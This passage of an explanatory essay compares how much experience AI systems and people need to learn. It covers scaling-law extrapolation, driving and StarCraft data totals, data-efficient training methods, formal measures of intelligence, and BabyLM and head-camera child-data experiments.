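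Taking *N* to infinity also raises a statistical problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs and then looked for other constants that matched the data equally well or better. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data, the predictions of how much computing a given loss would take differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended split of a budget between model size and data is robust, which is reassuring for planning a training run, but the argument about brains concerns models far outside the range of any experiment.

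The calculation is still useful against the simplest version of the size explanation, in which a brain is a very large language model that learns in the usual way. It can't rule out that another training method would do better. Dwarkesh Patel himself concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", so he accepts that the formula doesn't describe every learner.

### Driving and StarCraft

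A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to the LessWrong essay, the robotaxi company Waymo has driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla customers have driven 10 billion miles with the company's driver-assistance system on. At an average of 30 miles an hour, those distances take about 7 million and 330 million hours. Waymo's total is more than 300,000 times the teenager's practice.

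That comparison leaves out the teenager's childhood. Dwarkesh Patel includes 16 years of experience with the physical world and still finds a gap of 1,000 to 10,000 times. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's total driving time is about 3,500 times that, which is within his range, but Waymo's is only about 70 times. Miles driven are also a poor measure of training data, because a company may never train on most of what its cars record, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

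The LessWrong author suspects that the car's computer is a larger obstacle. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, whereas the brain has more than a thousand times as many synapses. On this view, the companies use enormous amounts of data to make up for a small model. But the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues counts against this explanation too. Exchanging α and β in the calculation shows that even unlimited data can make up for a model that is at most 7 to 10 times too small. If anything like it holds for driving, the small computer would limit how well the car can ever drive, as the author also believes, but it would not explain why the companies needed so many miles.

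Byrnes proposes a fairer comparison, in which a program spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours of driving practice. He says that no existing general learning method could then drive like a person, and that companies would have used such a method if it existed, because it would have been much easier than what they did. The LessWrong author agrees that a few ideas are still missing but doubts that such a method would have been much easier. The author gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is hundreds of times a teenager's practice but only an eighth of a teenager's life. Nobody has tried this, so the disagreement is still a matter of judgement.

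The figures for StarCraft II, a strategy game played in real time, are less certain than they look. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, in 2019. It began by imitating 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each come to about 18 years of play. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. The developers did not state how many years of play this involved, so the LessWrong author worked it out from their technical description. Twelve training set-ups each produced about 25,000 steps a second for 44 days, and each step covered about 0.369 seconds of the game:

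$$12 \times 25{,}000 \times 0.369 \times 44 \times 86{,}400 \approx 4.2 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds}$$

That is about 13,300 years of play. Another published estimate is 60,000 years. The smaller total covers all twelve set-ups, or about 1,100 years each. A person can become competitive in less than a year, and even ten hours of practice a day for ten years is the equivalent of about four years of non-stop play. By any of these figures, AlphaStar needed hundreds or thousands of times more play than a person, although its developers were trying to make it strong rather than to limit how much play it needed.

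Later game-playing programs need much less real play because they practise inside a learned model of the game. Byrnes thinks imagined practice should still count when comparing machines with people. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, played about 40 million games of chess against itself. If a successor played 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still want to know the total was 40 million. A person replaying a game in their head pays little attention to anything else, so a count of waking hours already includes that time. For a machine, a tester would have to record real and imagined practice separately.

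### What each new skill costs

Dwarkesh Patel argues that teaching a model each new skill takes many experts. This point avoids much of the difficulty of accounting for earlier learning, because the model is already trained. His examples in *The data black hole at the center of AI* include legal experts who write realistic securities filings and word-processing specialists who convert old documents into polished files. Suppliers of such data earn billions of dollars a year.

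The models also practise each task more often. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problem. These attempts count as practice even though they take computing time rather than human effort.

In reply, the LessWrong post gives examples of in-context learning. A good model can use a programming library after reading the documentation once, or follow the conventions of an unfamiliar codebase within a session. But this learning doesn't last, and AI developers probably wouldn't pay for so much expert work if a few examples in the input could replace it.

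Models may need so much data partly because training methods waste it. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving a pretrained model further training on mathematical text. The usual method used 73 billion tokens. They got better results from 4 billion by repeating the smaller sample and averaging the predictions of several models, which they count as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. That is still far more than a person needs to learn some mathematics, but it shows that models can learn as well from less data than they are usually given.

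### Getting more from the same data

Kim and colleagues estimate that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computing that developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers therefore have a growing reason to make do with less new text, even if that takes more computing. The simplest way is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes through a text are almost as good as the same amount of fresh text. After that the gains shrink, and with ordinary settings a model eventually begins to memorize its training text and gets worse on anything new.

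Kim and colleagues went further by training several models on the same 200 million tokens and averaging their predictions. Each model seems to pick up somewhat different patterns from the text. They also used larger models and stronger weight decay, and estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the limit of this combined method. A single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the improvement, so most of the gain does not require running many models after training.

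An open challenge called Slowrun allows unlimited computing on 100 million tokens, about as many as the words a child meets by age 13. *q0* (2026) reports that even its starting point for this challenge matched a reference model trained on ten times as much text, a billion tokens. Part of this gain arises because the reference model does badly with so little text, with a loss of 4.73 at 100 million tokens compared with 3.05 at a billion.

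In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a model to write additional training text. They find pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program based on it, and train a model to produce one from the other. This model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and a final model trains on the old and new text together. They compare the final model with one trained on the original text 20 times over and one with access to 20 times as much real text. All three use the same number of training tokens.

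The synthetic documents consistently beat repetition. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same method, reports that they closed up to 60% of the performance gap to the model with more real text. This doesn't mean that they replaced 60% of the missing data. Even the smallest collection in these experiments had 10 billion tokens, about 50 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

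Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained a model on data that contain no language. A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells each change at every step according to their neighbours. They used a different randomly generated rule for each grid and trained the model to predict what came next, which required inferring the rule from the earlier steps. After 164 million tokens of this, ordinary training on text was up to 1.6 times faster. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, fell by up to 6% in their main comparisons. Preparing the model with the grids also worked better than preparing it with 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

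A later test casts doubt on most of this gain. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the experiments and at first found a similar improvement of 5.4%. They then started part of the model with smaller random numbers. This alone improved the model without cellular automata by 9%, and the difference between the two models disappeared. When they gave every method the same amount of computing, repeating 100 million tokens of real text gave lower loss than replacing some of that training with any of the artificial data.

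The grids did help when Stern and colleagues added them to only 50 or 100 million tokens of text without reducing the other training. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Such artificial data is therefore probably of little use to commercial developers, but it could help someone who wants a model to learn from only as much language as a child receives. It would also count as part of the starting state, so a tester would have to decide whether to allow it.

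Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, reduced the data needed by choosing which data to collect, whereas the methods described so far use a fixed body of text more thoroughly. They worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers from a model and a second model learns to predict their choices. The usual procedure collects all the comparisons before training begins. They instead updated both models after every 64 comparisons and used the uncertainty of the predictions to select pairs of answers whose comparison would be informative. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their model did as well as one trained in the usual way on 200,000.

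The choices came from another AI model that had learned to imitate human judgements, so the experiment doesn't show that real people's choices would give the same tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues also project an eventual thousandfold saving, with a million comparisons replacing a billion. They extrapolated that figure from their curves, since their experiments had only 200,000 training prompts.

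## How learning ability can be scored

Researchers report data savings, such as the tenfold saving of Asghari and colleagues, by comparing two learners at one chosen level of performance. The ratio changes at another level or with another kind of score, and sometimes the other learner does better.

### Scores from a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against experience. The simplest scores each reduce the curve to one number. A tester can measure how much experience the learner needed to reach a set level, how well it performed after a fixed amount of experience, or the area under the curve, which reflects its average performance along the way.

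Suppose two learners practise the same game for 100 hours and take a test, marked out of 100, every 20 hours:

| Hours of practice | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0 | 50 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 65 |
| Learner B | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 |

A reaches 50 marks in 20 hours and B in 60. Only B reaches 70, after about 76 hours, and B also has the higher final mark. A has the larger area under the curve, averaging about 54 marks over the 100 hours compared with 41 for B. But if both then stay at their final marks, B's average overtakes A's at about 151 hours, so which learner has the larger area depends on how long the test runs.

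Chollet recommends fixing a level of skill that all the learners can reach and comparing how much experience each needs to get there. He argues that efficiency means little when learners end up at very different levels. In a whole-course test, that level is a professor's, so a slow start like B's would not count against a learner if it led to a higher finish. The drawback is that a learner who never reaches the target gets no score, however close it came, so the tester would also want some lower targets.

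Each of these scores covers a single task. A person learns many things on the way to becoming a university professor, so a tester also needs a way to combine scores from different tasks.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed combining every task that a computer could simulate. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent doesn't know the environment in advance and has to work out how to collect as much reward as possible. Its score is:

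$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. *E* is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so the weight 2^(−*K*) halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

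*V* adds up rewards from the first step onwards, so it resembles the area under a learning curve, and slow learning can lower the score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can choose "up" or "down" and earns a reward only when it switches from its previous choice. The available reward halves at every step. An agent that repeats the same choice for ten steps before it discovers the pattern has lost 99.9% of what it could have earned.

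The weights favour simple environments partly because a sum over infinitely many environments cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter also appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting is also a practical disadvantage in a test of human-like learning, because most of the weight falls on environments with very short descriptions, which are more like small puzzles than like chemistry or French.

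Legg and Hutter could rank some simple agents by reasoning alone. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because Deep Blue can only play chess. They did not know where a person would rank. Much of the brain is specialized for processing signals from human sense organs, so they thought people might score no better than some learning algorithms.

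### Why nobody can calculate it

Finding *K* for an environment requires showing that no shorter program describes it. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them, so no procedure can calculate *K* in every case.

*K* also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That is small relative to a large *K*, but *K* is an exponent here, so a translator of only 20 bits could change the relative weight of an environment by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the language was simple.

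Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that without such a restriction it can be arbitrarily large. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible universal-intelligence score. AIXI assigns some probability to every computable environment, with more for those that have short descriptions, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter took an arbitrary behaviour, such as always pressing the same button, and constructed a language that gives a great deal of weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent keeps to the chosen behaviour, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else.

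An AIXI that uses this language keeps pressing the button unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because the odd environment looks normal as long as the agent keeps pressing. This AIXI scores about as badly as button-pressing itself when judged in an ordinary language, while button-pressing scores close to the maximum when judged in the odd one. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone finds a natural choice of language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only languages with a short translator to or from a standard one, but finds that someone would still have to choose the standard language.

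### Approximations

One way around the problem of calculating *K* is to use a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time. Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses such a measure for letter sequences like those in an IQ test. According to Legg and Hutter, "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 (the answer is m), and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12 (the answer is g). In each question, one explanation is much simpler than the others, which makes the choice of programming language matter less. People have taken the test, with results that Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable. Legg and Hutter object that the test covers only prediction, because the person taking it never has to act and deal with the consequences.

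Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, kept the actions and replaced the infinite sum with a random sample. They generated random programs in BF, a tiny programming language whose standard version has eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Every additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so simple environments turn up more often. A plain average of the agent's rewards therefore already includes the weighting:

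$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

*N* is the number of sampled programs, and each *V̂* is the total reward from one trial in the environment that program *p*ᵢ describes. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, since these might never finish. One bit in each program controlled whether its rewards were reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. They also gave every trial a fixed length and counted late rewards as fully as early ones, because favoring early rewards would give the least weight to the period when the agent had learned most.

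Legg and Veness point out that the choice of language affects which agents score well. Lisp, which is built around lists, would favour agents that are good with lists, and Prolog, which is built around logical rules, would favour agents that are good at logic. For agents meant to work in the real world, the best complex language would be one that resembled the real world, but it would be far harder to build.

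Even a perfect approximation of Legg and Hutter's measure would leave out information that a whole-course test needs, because they deliberately ignore how an agent works and where its abilities came from. They accept that a huge table of prepared answers would score as highly as a brilliant learner if it collected the same rewards.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet puts the learner's starting point into the formula. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns priors and experience into skill at new tasks. A single task contributes:

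$$\text{task value} \times \text{target skill} \times \text{average of}\left[\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

The average covers the different courses of training, or curricula, that the learner might go through, and a curriculum that fails to bring it to the target skill adds nothing. The full score is the average over a chosen range of tasks:

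$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

For each task *T*, ω is its value and θ is the target skill. *P_C* is the probability of curriculum *C*, and the other letters stand for the quantities in the fraction.

Those quantities are all relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task at the target level. If that program is 1,000 bits long and the learner's starting state supplies 200 of them, its priors are 0.2. Experience is the sum of the useful bits that each step of practice offers and the learner doesn't yet have. Irrelevant data adds nothing to this sum, and neither does repeating a lesson the learner has already absorbed. But if a slow learner needs a lesson several times, each repetition adds to the sum.

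Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing once one has the learner's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly during practice. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. During practice, the learner finds that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails if the test shows that −0.1 is also "true". A learner that had stored both examples and copied the answer of the nearest one would have been right. The simplest rule that fits past examples can therefore fail on new ones, which fits poorly with the weight Legg and Hutter give to simplicity.

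In an example with invented figures, a novice has priors of 0.2, needs 0.4 of experience and faces a generalization difficulty of 0.5, so its fraction is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.83. A veteran has priors of 0.6 and needs only 0.2 of experience. Its difficulty is 0.3, because its starting state already covers more of the solution. Its fraction is 0.3/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.375, which is less than half the novice's even though the veteran reaches the target with half the experience.

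A model whose weights already contain everything an examination requires faces almost no generalization difficulty, so its score is close to zero even if it answers every question correctly. Unlike a count of training tokens, the formula weighs pretraining data by its relevance to the task. If a model trained on 15 trillion tokens is tested on chess, the chess books in its training data lower its score, but the cookery books barely affect it.

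Most of the formula cannot be measured at present. A tester can choose the target skill and the value of each task, and an ordinary test can show whether a learner has reached the target. But nobody knows the shortest program that plays chess like a grandmaster or does a chemist's work, and no general method could find it. Priors, experience and generalization difficulty all depend on that program. A newborn's starting state is also largely unknown. A language model's developers have a record of every weight, but they cannot say how many bits the weights contribute to a given task. Averaging over curricula for a person would require raising the same child many times.

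Chollet acknowledges that quantifying prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing learners with similar priors, listing those priors explicitly, and counting the experience each learner needs to reach the same level. In practice, this amounts to the simplest of the learning-curve scores. His ARC puzzles follow the same approach. Each gives about three worked examples and is meant to require only the core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants.

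The formula also resets the learner to its starting state before each new task, although Chollet says that one could extend it to lifelong learning. Without that extension, the formula gives no credit when knowing arithmetic helps a learner pick up algebra faster, and a long education depends on such gains. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion, objects that the everyday idea of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to skill-acquisition efficiency. It accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence, which is all a test of learning requires.

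### Predicting an unknown stream

Neither of these formulas requires the learner to start with a blank state. The Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB; Šprogar, 2026) makes a blank state the first of its twelve requirements. It feeds a program a stream of ten-bit inputs, and the program has to predict each input before it arrives. The bits could represent pixels, sounds or anything else, and the program isn't told what they mean.

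The typical task is a sequence of seven inputs. No bit may be 1 in two consecutive inputs, which imitates the short pause a neuron needs between signals. About 2⁴⁹ repeating sequences satisfy this rule, so a program could not realistically store them all in advance. Šprogar counts a sequence as learned when the program can reproduce it unaided, and learning time is the number of inputs up to that point. For example, a program that needs twelve repetitions of a seven-input sequence has a learning time of 84, while the time is infinite if the program never learns the sequence.

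Several requirements concern how the program changes as it learns. The same inputs must always produce the same internal state, every input must leave a permanent trace, and the order of the inputs must matter. The program must be able to learn any permitted two-step sequence, whatever it has learned before, but must eventually run out of room for longer ones. It must handle sequences of different lengths, and its learning time must depend on both the sequence and its earlier experience. In other tests, it must restore a corrupted input and predict the unseen continuation of a sequence better than chance. Its updates must not become slower as it learns more.

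A program has to pass every test 5,000 times, and a single failure fails the whole benchmark. A program with a 99.9% chance of passing each independent trial has less than a 1% chance of passing all 5,000. Failing the benchmark therefore does not show how close a program came to passing.

As of January 2026, no artificial system that Šprogar had evaluated met all the requirements. Language models fail the first requirement because of their pretraining. He also asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to write programs that would pass, but none did when he ran them. He did not test people. He argues that brains plausibly meet many of the requirements, although an adult no longer has a blank start, and nobody can inspect the internal state of a person's cortex as the tests demand.

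Some of the requirements describe brains more than learning. For example, a program that used random numbers as it learned would fail, however well it learned. More importantly, learning time must vary, but none of the twelve requirements limits how long it can be. A program that needed a million repetitions could in principle meet the same requirements as one that needed ten. AGITB could help check that a learner starts without knowledge of its environment, but it does not measure sample efficiency. Šprogar says that passing would not qualify a system as general intelligence, because the tests leave out reasoning, abstraction and language.

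### Ranking a system against adults

A tester can score learning without absolute units by measuring what share of people a system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues, including Shane Legg, propose this in Google DeepMind's cognitive framework. They would give AI systems and a sample of adults the same unpublished tasks, instructions and tools. A system's score on each of the framework's ten faculties would be the percentage of those adults it beats.

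Their learning faculty covers six abilities:

- forming concepts from examples
- associating things that occur together
- learning from reward and punishment
- learning by watching others
- acquiring a skill through practice
- learning new language, including programming languages

They treat memory as a faculty separate from learning. A system that cannot take in a new fact has a learning problem, while one that takes it in and later loses it has a memory problem. They also say that robust systems should keep learning over time and retain what they learn.

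The proposal itself contains no results. Burnell and colleagues published three profiles in March 2026, all of hypothetical systems, and said they were still developing tests with academic researchers.

If each learning task limits the time or the number of examples, the percentile expresses the final level after a fixed budget. Unlike Chollet's fraction, it could be measured with ordinary experiments. But like an exam score, it doesn't account for how much the system had already learned. It also can't separate systems that beat everyone in the sample, even if one needs half as many examples as the best person and another needs a hundredth as many. Legg and Hutter rejected scores relative to a human population for a similar reason, since the differences between machines could be many orders of magnitude.

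### Which tasks count

Any average over tasks depends on which ones the tester includes and how much weight each gets. Suppose one learner scores 0.9 on algebra and 0.3 on conversation, while another scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, the first learner leads by 0.60 to 0.55. If conversation counts twice as much, the second leads by 0.57 to 0.50. Legg and Hutter tried to remove this choice by including every computable environment, but the weights still depend on which reference machine the tester uses. Chollet openly calls the value of a range of tasks subjective and proposes using tasks that matter to people.

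He does so partly because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can find their way in two dimensions, do less well in three and are effectively lost in four.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. In their view, evolution made people very good at adapting to tasks that mattered for survival, and people think their intelligence is general only because they cannot see their blind spots. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is much weaker than an ordinary chess program. Instead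 of general intelligence, they propose aiming for systems that can learn to surpass people at anything important, and measuring progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues report a reply from Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Both say that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious, and that even if it were true, real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

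Both sides can be right, because one describes an ideal brain and the other an actual one. But Carlsen's chess is weak evidence about learning, because the comparison is between final levels of skill. Ranking by the experience needed to reach a given level may reverse the order. A person who played 20 games a day for thirty years would play about 219,000 games, far fewer than AlphaZero's 40 million.

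Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that universal competence is impossible. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and point out that a finite amount of energy, divided among infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem assumes all environments are equally likely, which their formula does not. The energy argument is a better objection to building an agent that does well everywhere, but it is weaker for the narrow range of tasks people learn, because those tasks have so much in common. A student who learns algebra once can use it in both physics and economics.

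The dispute over the word "general" matters less than it seems to for a whole-course test, because the test covers what a person learns between birth and a professorship, whether or not we call that range general. It can leave out four-dimensional mazes, which people would fail too. Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's use of the word a contradiction, but the measure they prefer, speed of adaptation, is close to his. The tester would still have to choose the subjects, since a professor of law and a professor of physics have learned different things.

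### Computation and energy

None of these scores covers all the resources and risks involved in learning. Chollet's formula leaves out computation, time, energy and risk, which he says a later version could add. Legg and Hutter leave them out on principle. They discuss several definitions that treat efficiency as part of intelligence, including Ray Kurzweil's, which refers to the optimal use of limited resources, but their own definition considers only how well an agent performs.

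Chollet suggests that efficiency with information often stands in for efficiency with energy and for safety. This makes sense for an animal, which has to move about and risk injury to gain experience. For language models, however, using less information can take more energy. The methods Kim and colleagues used to save text, for example, all took more computation. A score based only on the amount of text would show a large improvement without counting the extra computation.

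Extra computation is no objection if the tester wants to know whether a machine can learn from as little experience as a person, but computation and energy have to count if the tester wants to know whether it learns with as few resources. Merging everything into one score would require deciding how much energy is equivalent to a token of text, and a different choice could change the ranking. It is therefore better to report experience, computation and energy separately, much as Burnell and colleagues propose to measure response speed without making it one of their ten faculties.

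## Training on a child's experience

A person's experience is much harder to record than a machine's computation and energy use, and researchers have come close only for the first few years of life. Some have trained models on child-sized samples of that experience, which is the nearest anyone has come to the start of a whole-course test. These experiments have used text in the quantity a child might hear, video from a camera worn on a toddler's head, or much of the speech in a home.

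### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on no more words than a child could have encountered. One track allows 100 million words, the usual estimate for a 13-year-old, and another allows 10 million. Entrants may assemble their own text or use a supplied collection. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of the 100-million-word collection: about 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia and 9 million from conversations. The total is realistic for a child, but less than a third of the words were spoken to children, and all of them are supplied as text, with the gaps between words already marked.

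Until 2025, entrants could train their models on the same text as often as they liked. The organizers noticed that more passes gave better scores, which favoured teams with more computers, and they considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. They therefore capped the total number of words a model could train on, repeats included, at 1 billion for the larger track and 100 million for the smaller, which allows ten passes through a full-sized collection. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules still don't limit computation, so a team can use more of it on each word.

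Entrants also submit copies of the model saved at set points during training, which lets the organizers plot learning curves. The tests cover grammar, understanding and resemblance to people:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| BLiMP | Give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one |
| EWoK | Show common sense and some knowledge of how conversation works |
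| Entity tracking | Choose the right contents of a box, from five options, after a series of moves |
| COMPS | Infer that an invented kind of thing has the properties of its wider category |
| Invented words | Choose among forms such as "ved", "veeded" and "vode" for the past tense of "veed", in line with people's preferences |
| Reading times | Find surprising the words that people read slowly |
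| Word learning | Learn words at relative ages like those of children |

The last two tests use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the 2026 round kept most of these tests and added another, Global PIQA, shortly before the deadline so that entrants would have little time to tune their models to it.

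The 2026 round also added Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores on 6 May were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. The English model was trained on about 100 million words and the other two on 50 million. Random guessing would score 50%, so a model that reliably got 61.5% of the English pairs right and guessed the rest would match the best English score. *Right Tool, Right Job* also describes a French model that scored 85.97% after training on at most 100 million words, but it took a different test, in Quebec French, so its higher score doesn't show that it has learned its language better.

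Comparisons with large models and people are less exact. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which covers the first round, reported that large language models typically used 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as a child and still did worse than people on many tests. The best large models have improved greatly since then, but the gap in data remains.

The organizers of the 2025 round concluded that models trained on so little text do not develop robust in-context learning, a limitation that matters more for the later part of the course. Some of the understanding tests require fine-tuning the model on examples, and the organizers had tried to replace this with instructions in the model's input. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal circuits needed for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, several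 times the roughly 350 million words a person meets in thirty years. Another architecture or training method might produce the ability sooner, but on present evidence a model trained on a professor's lifetime of words would not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in its input, as a schoolchild can from a few examples on a page.

### Which methods helped

The winning entries mostly changed the model's design or its training exercise. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined two exercises: predicting the next token and filling in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The 2025 winners included a diffusion language model, a mixture-of-experts model (which uses only part of its network for each token), and a model trained by reinforcement learning with a teacher. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* reports that the winner on standard language tests with 10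 million words of training data used the hidden-token exercise and adjusted which tokens to hide during training. Hiding tokens may suit small datasets because each pass can hide different ones, making a repeated sentence a new exercise.

The most common approach among entrants in 2025, as in earlier rounds, was curriculum learning, which means putting the training material in a helpful order, usually from easy to hard. Charpentier and colleagues found that it was not among the most effective. This is weak evidence about schooling. A pupil who has missed algebra will get little from a calculus lesson, but most of the supplied text is ordinary language with no such prerequisites. A curriculum for a whole education would have to put subjects in order, which BabyLM doesn't test.

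Adding pictures has helped surprisingly little. No entry beat the organizers' own image-and-text models in 2024, and such models remained hard to train in 2025. The supplied pictures come with captions written for them, unlike what a child sees while an adult talks. The design of the track or the models may be the problem, rather than vision itself.

A track introduced in 2025 let a larger model act as a teacher, correcting or grading the learner's writing. The learner could receive at most 100 million words from outside, including the teacher's. Entries beat the organizers' baseline, but scores were generally higher in the ordinary 100-million-word track. One permitted teacher was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Its corrections and grades reflect training on trillions of tokens of text, but only the words it passes to the learner count toward the limit. A whole-course test would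 need to treat such a teacher as help and report the teacher's training separately.

### Words and pictures from one child

Other researchers have used recordings of a child's experience rather than imitating its quantity. SAYCam contains video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) reports a total of about 500 hours, recorded for an hour or two a week, with 221 hours from the first child, 141 from the second and 137 from the third.

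The best-known experiment used part of the video from one of them, a boy in Australia called Sam. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly ordinary network on 61 hours of footage from when he was 6 to 25 months old, about 1% of his waking time. The researchers paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 utterances by people around him, according to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024). The pairs were often unhelpful. In one, Sam looks at a shape sorter while a parent says that he likes the string.

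The network learned by bringing together frames and words that occurred at the same time and pushing apart those that didn't. In its usual form, this contrastive training minimizes the following loss for each frame *i*:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,u_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,u_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here *v* is the network's numerical code for a frame, *u* is its code for an utterance, and "sim" measures how alike two codes are. The sum runs over the utterances in the current batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss favours the closest match. The loss is small when a frame's code is more like the code for its own utterance than the codes for the others. People may often say "ball" when no ball is in view, but these errors tend to cancel out if balls are visible more often when the word is said than when it isn't.

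After training, the network matched words such as "ball", "cat" and "car" to pictures more often than not, according to Science News' *How do babies learn words?* (2024). It also recognized new examples of the same things, so it hadn't simply memorized the training frames. But its training loss had a built-in assumption that speech tends to be about what is in view, and it received typed transcripts, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound. Scientific American therefore went too far in taking the result to show that a learner doesn't need preprogrammed assumptions to pick up word meanings quickly.

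One weakness of the experiment was its reliance on a single child, because people had transcribed only part of the video by hand. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used automatic transcription to obtain about seven times as much training data and built separate training sets and tests for all three children.

An ordinary network also goes through its data many times in shuffled order, which a child cannot do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a model can learn to match words with objects from a single pass through the video in the order it was recorded. This task therefore does not require repeated, shuffled passes, at least when the model gets the words as text.

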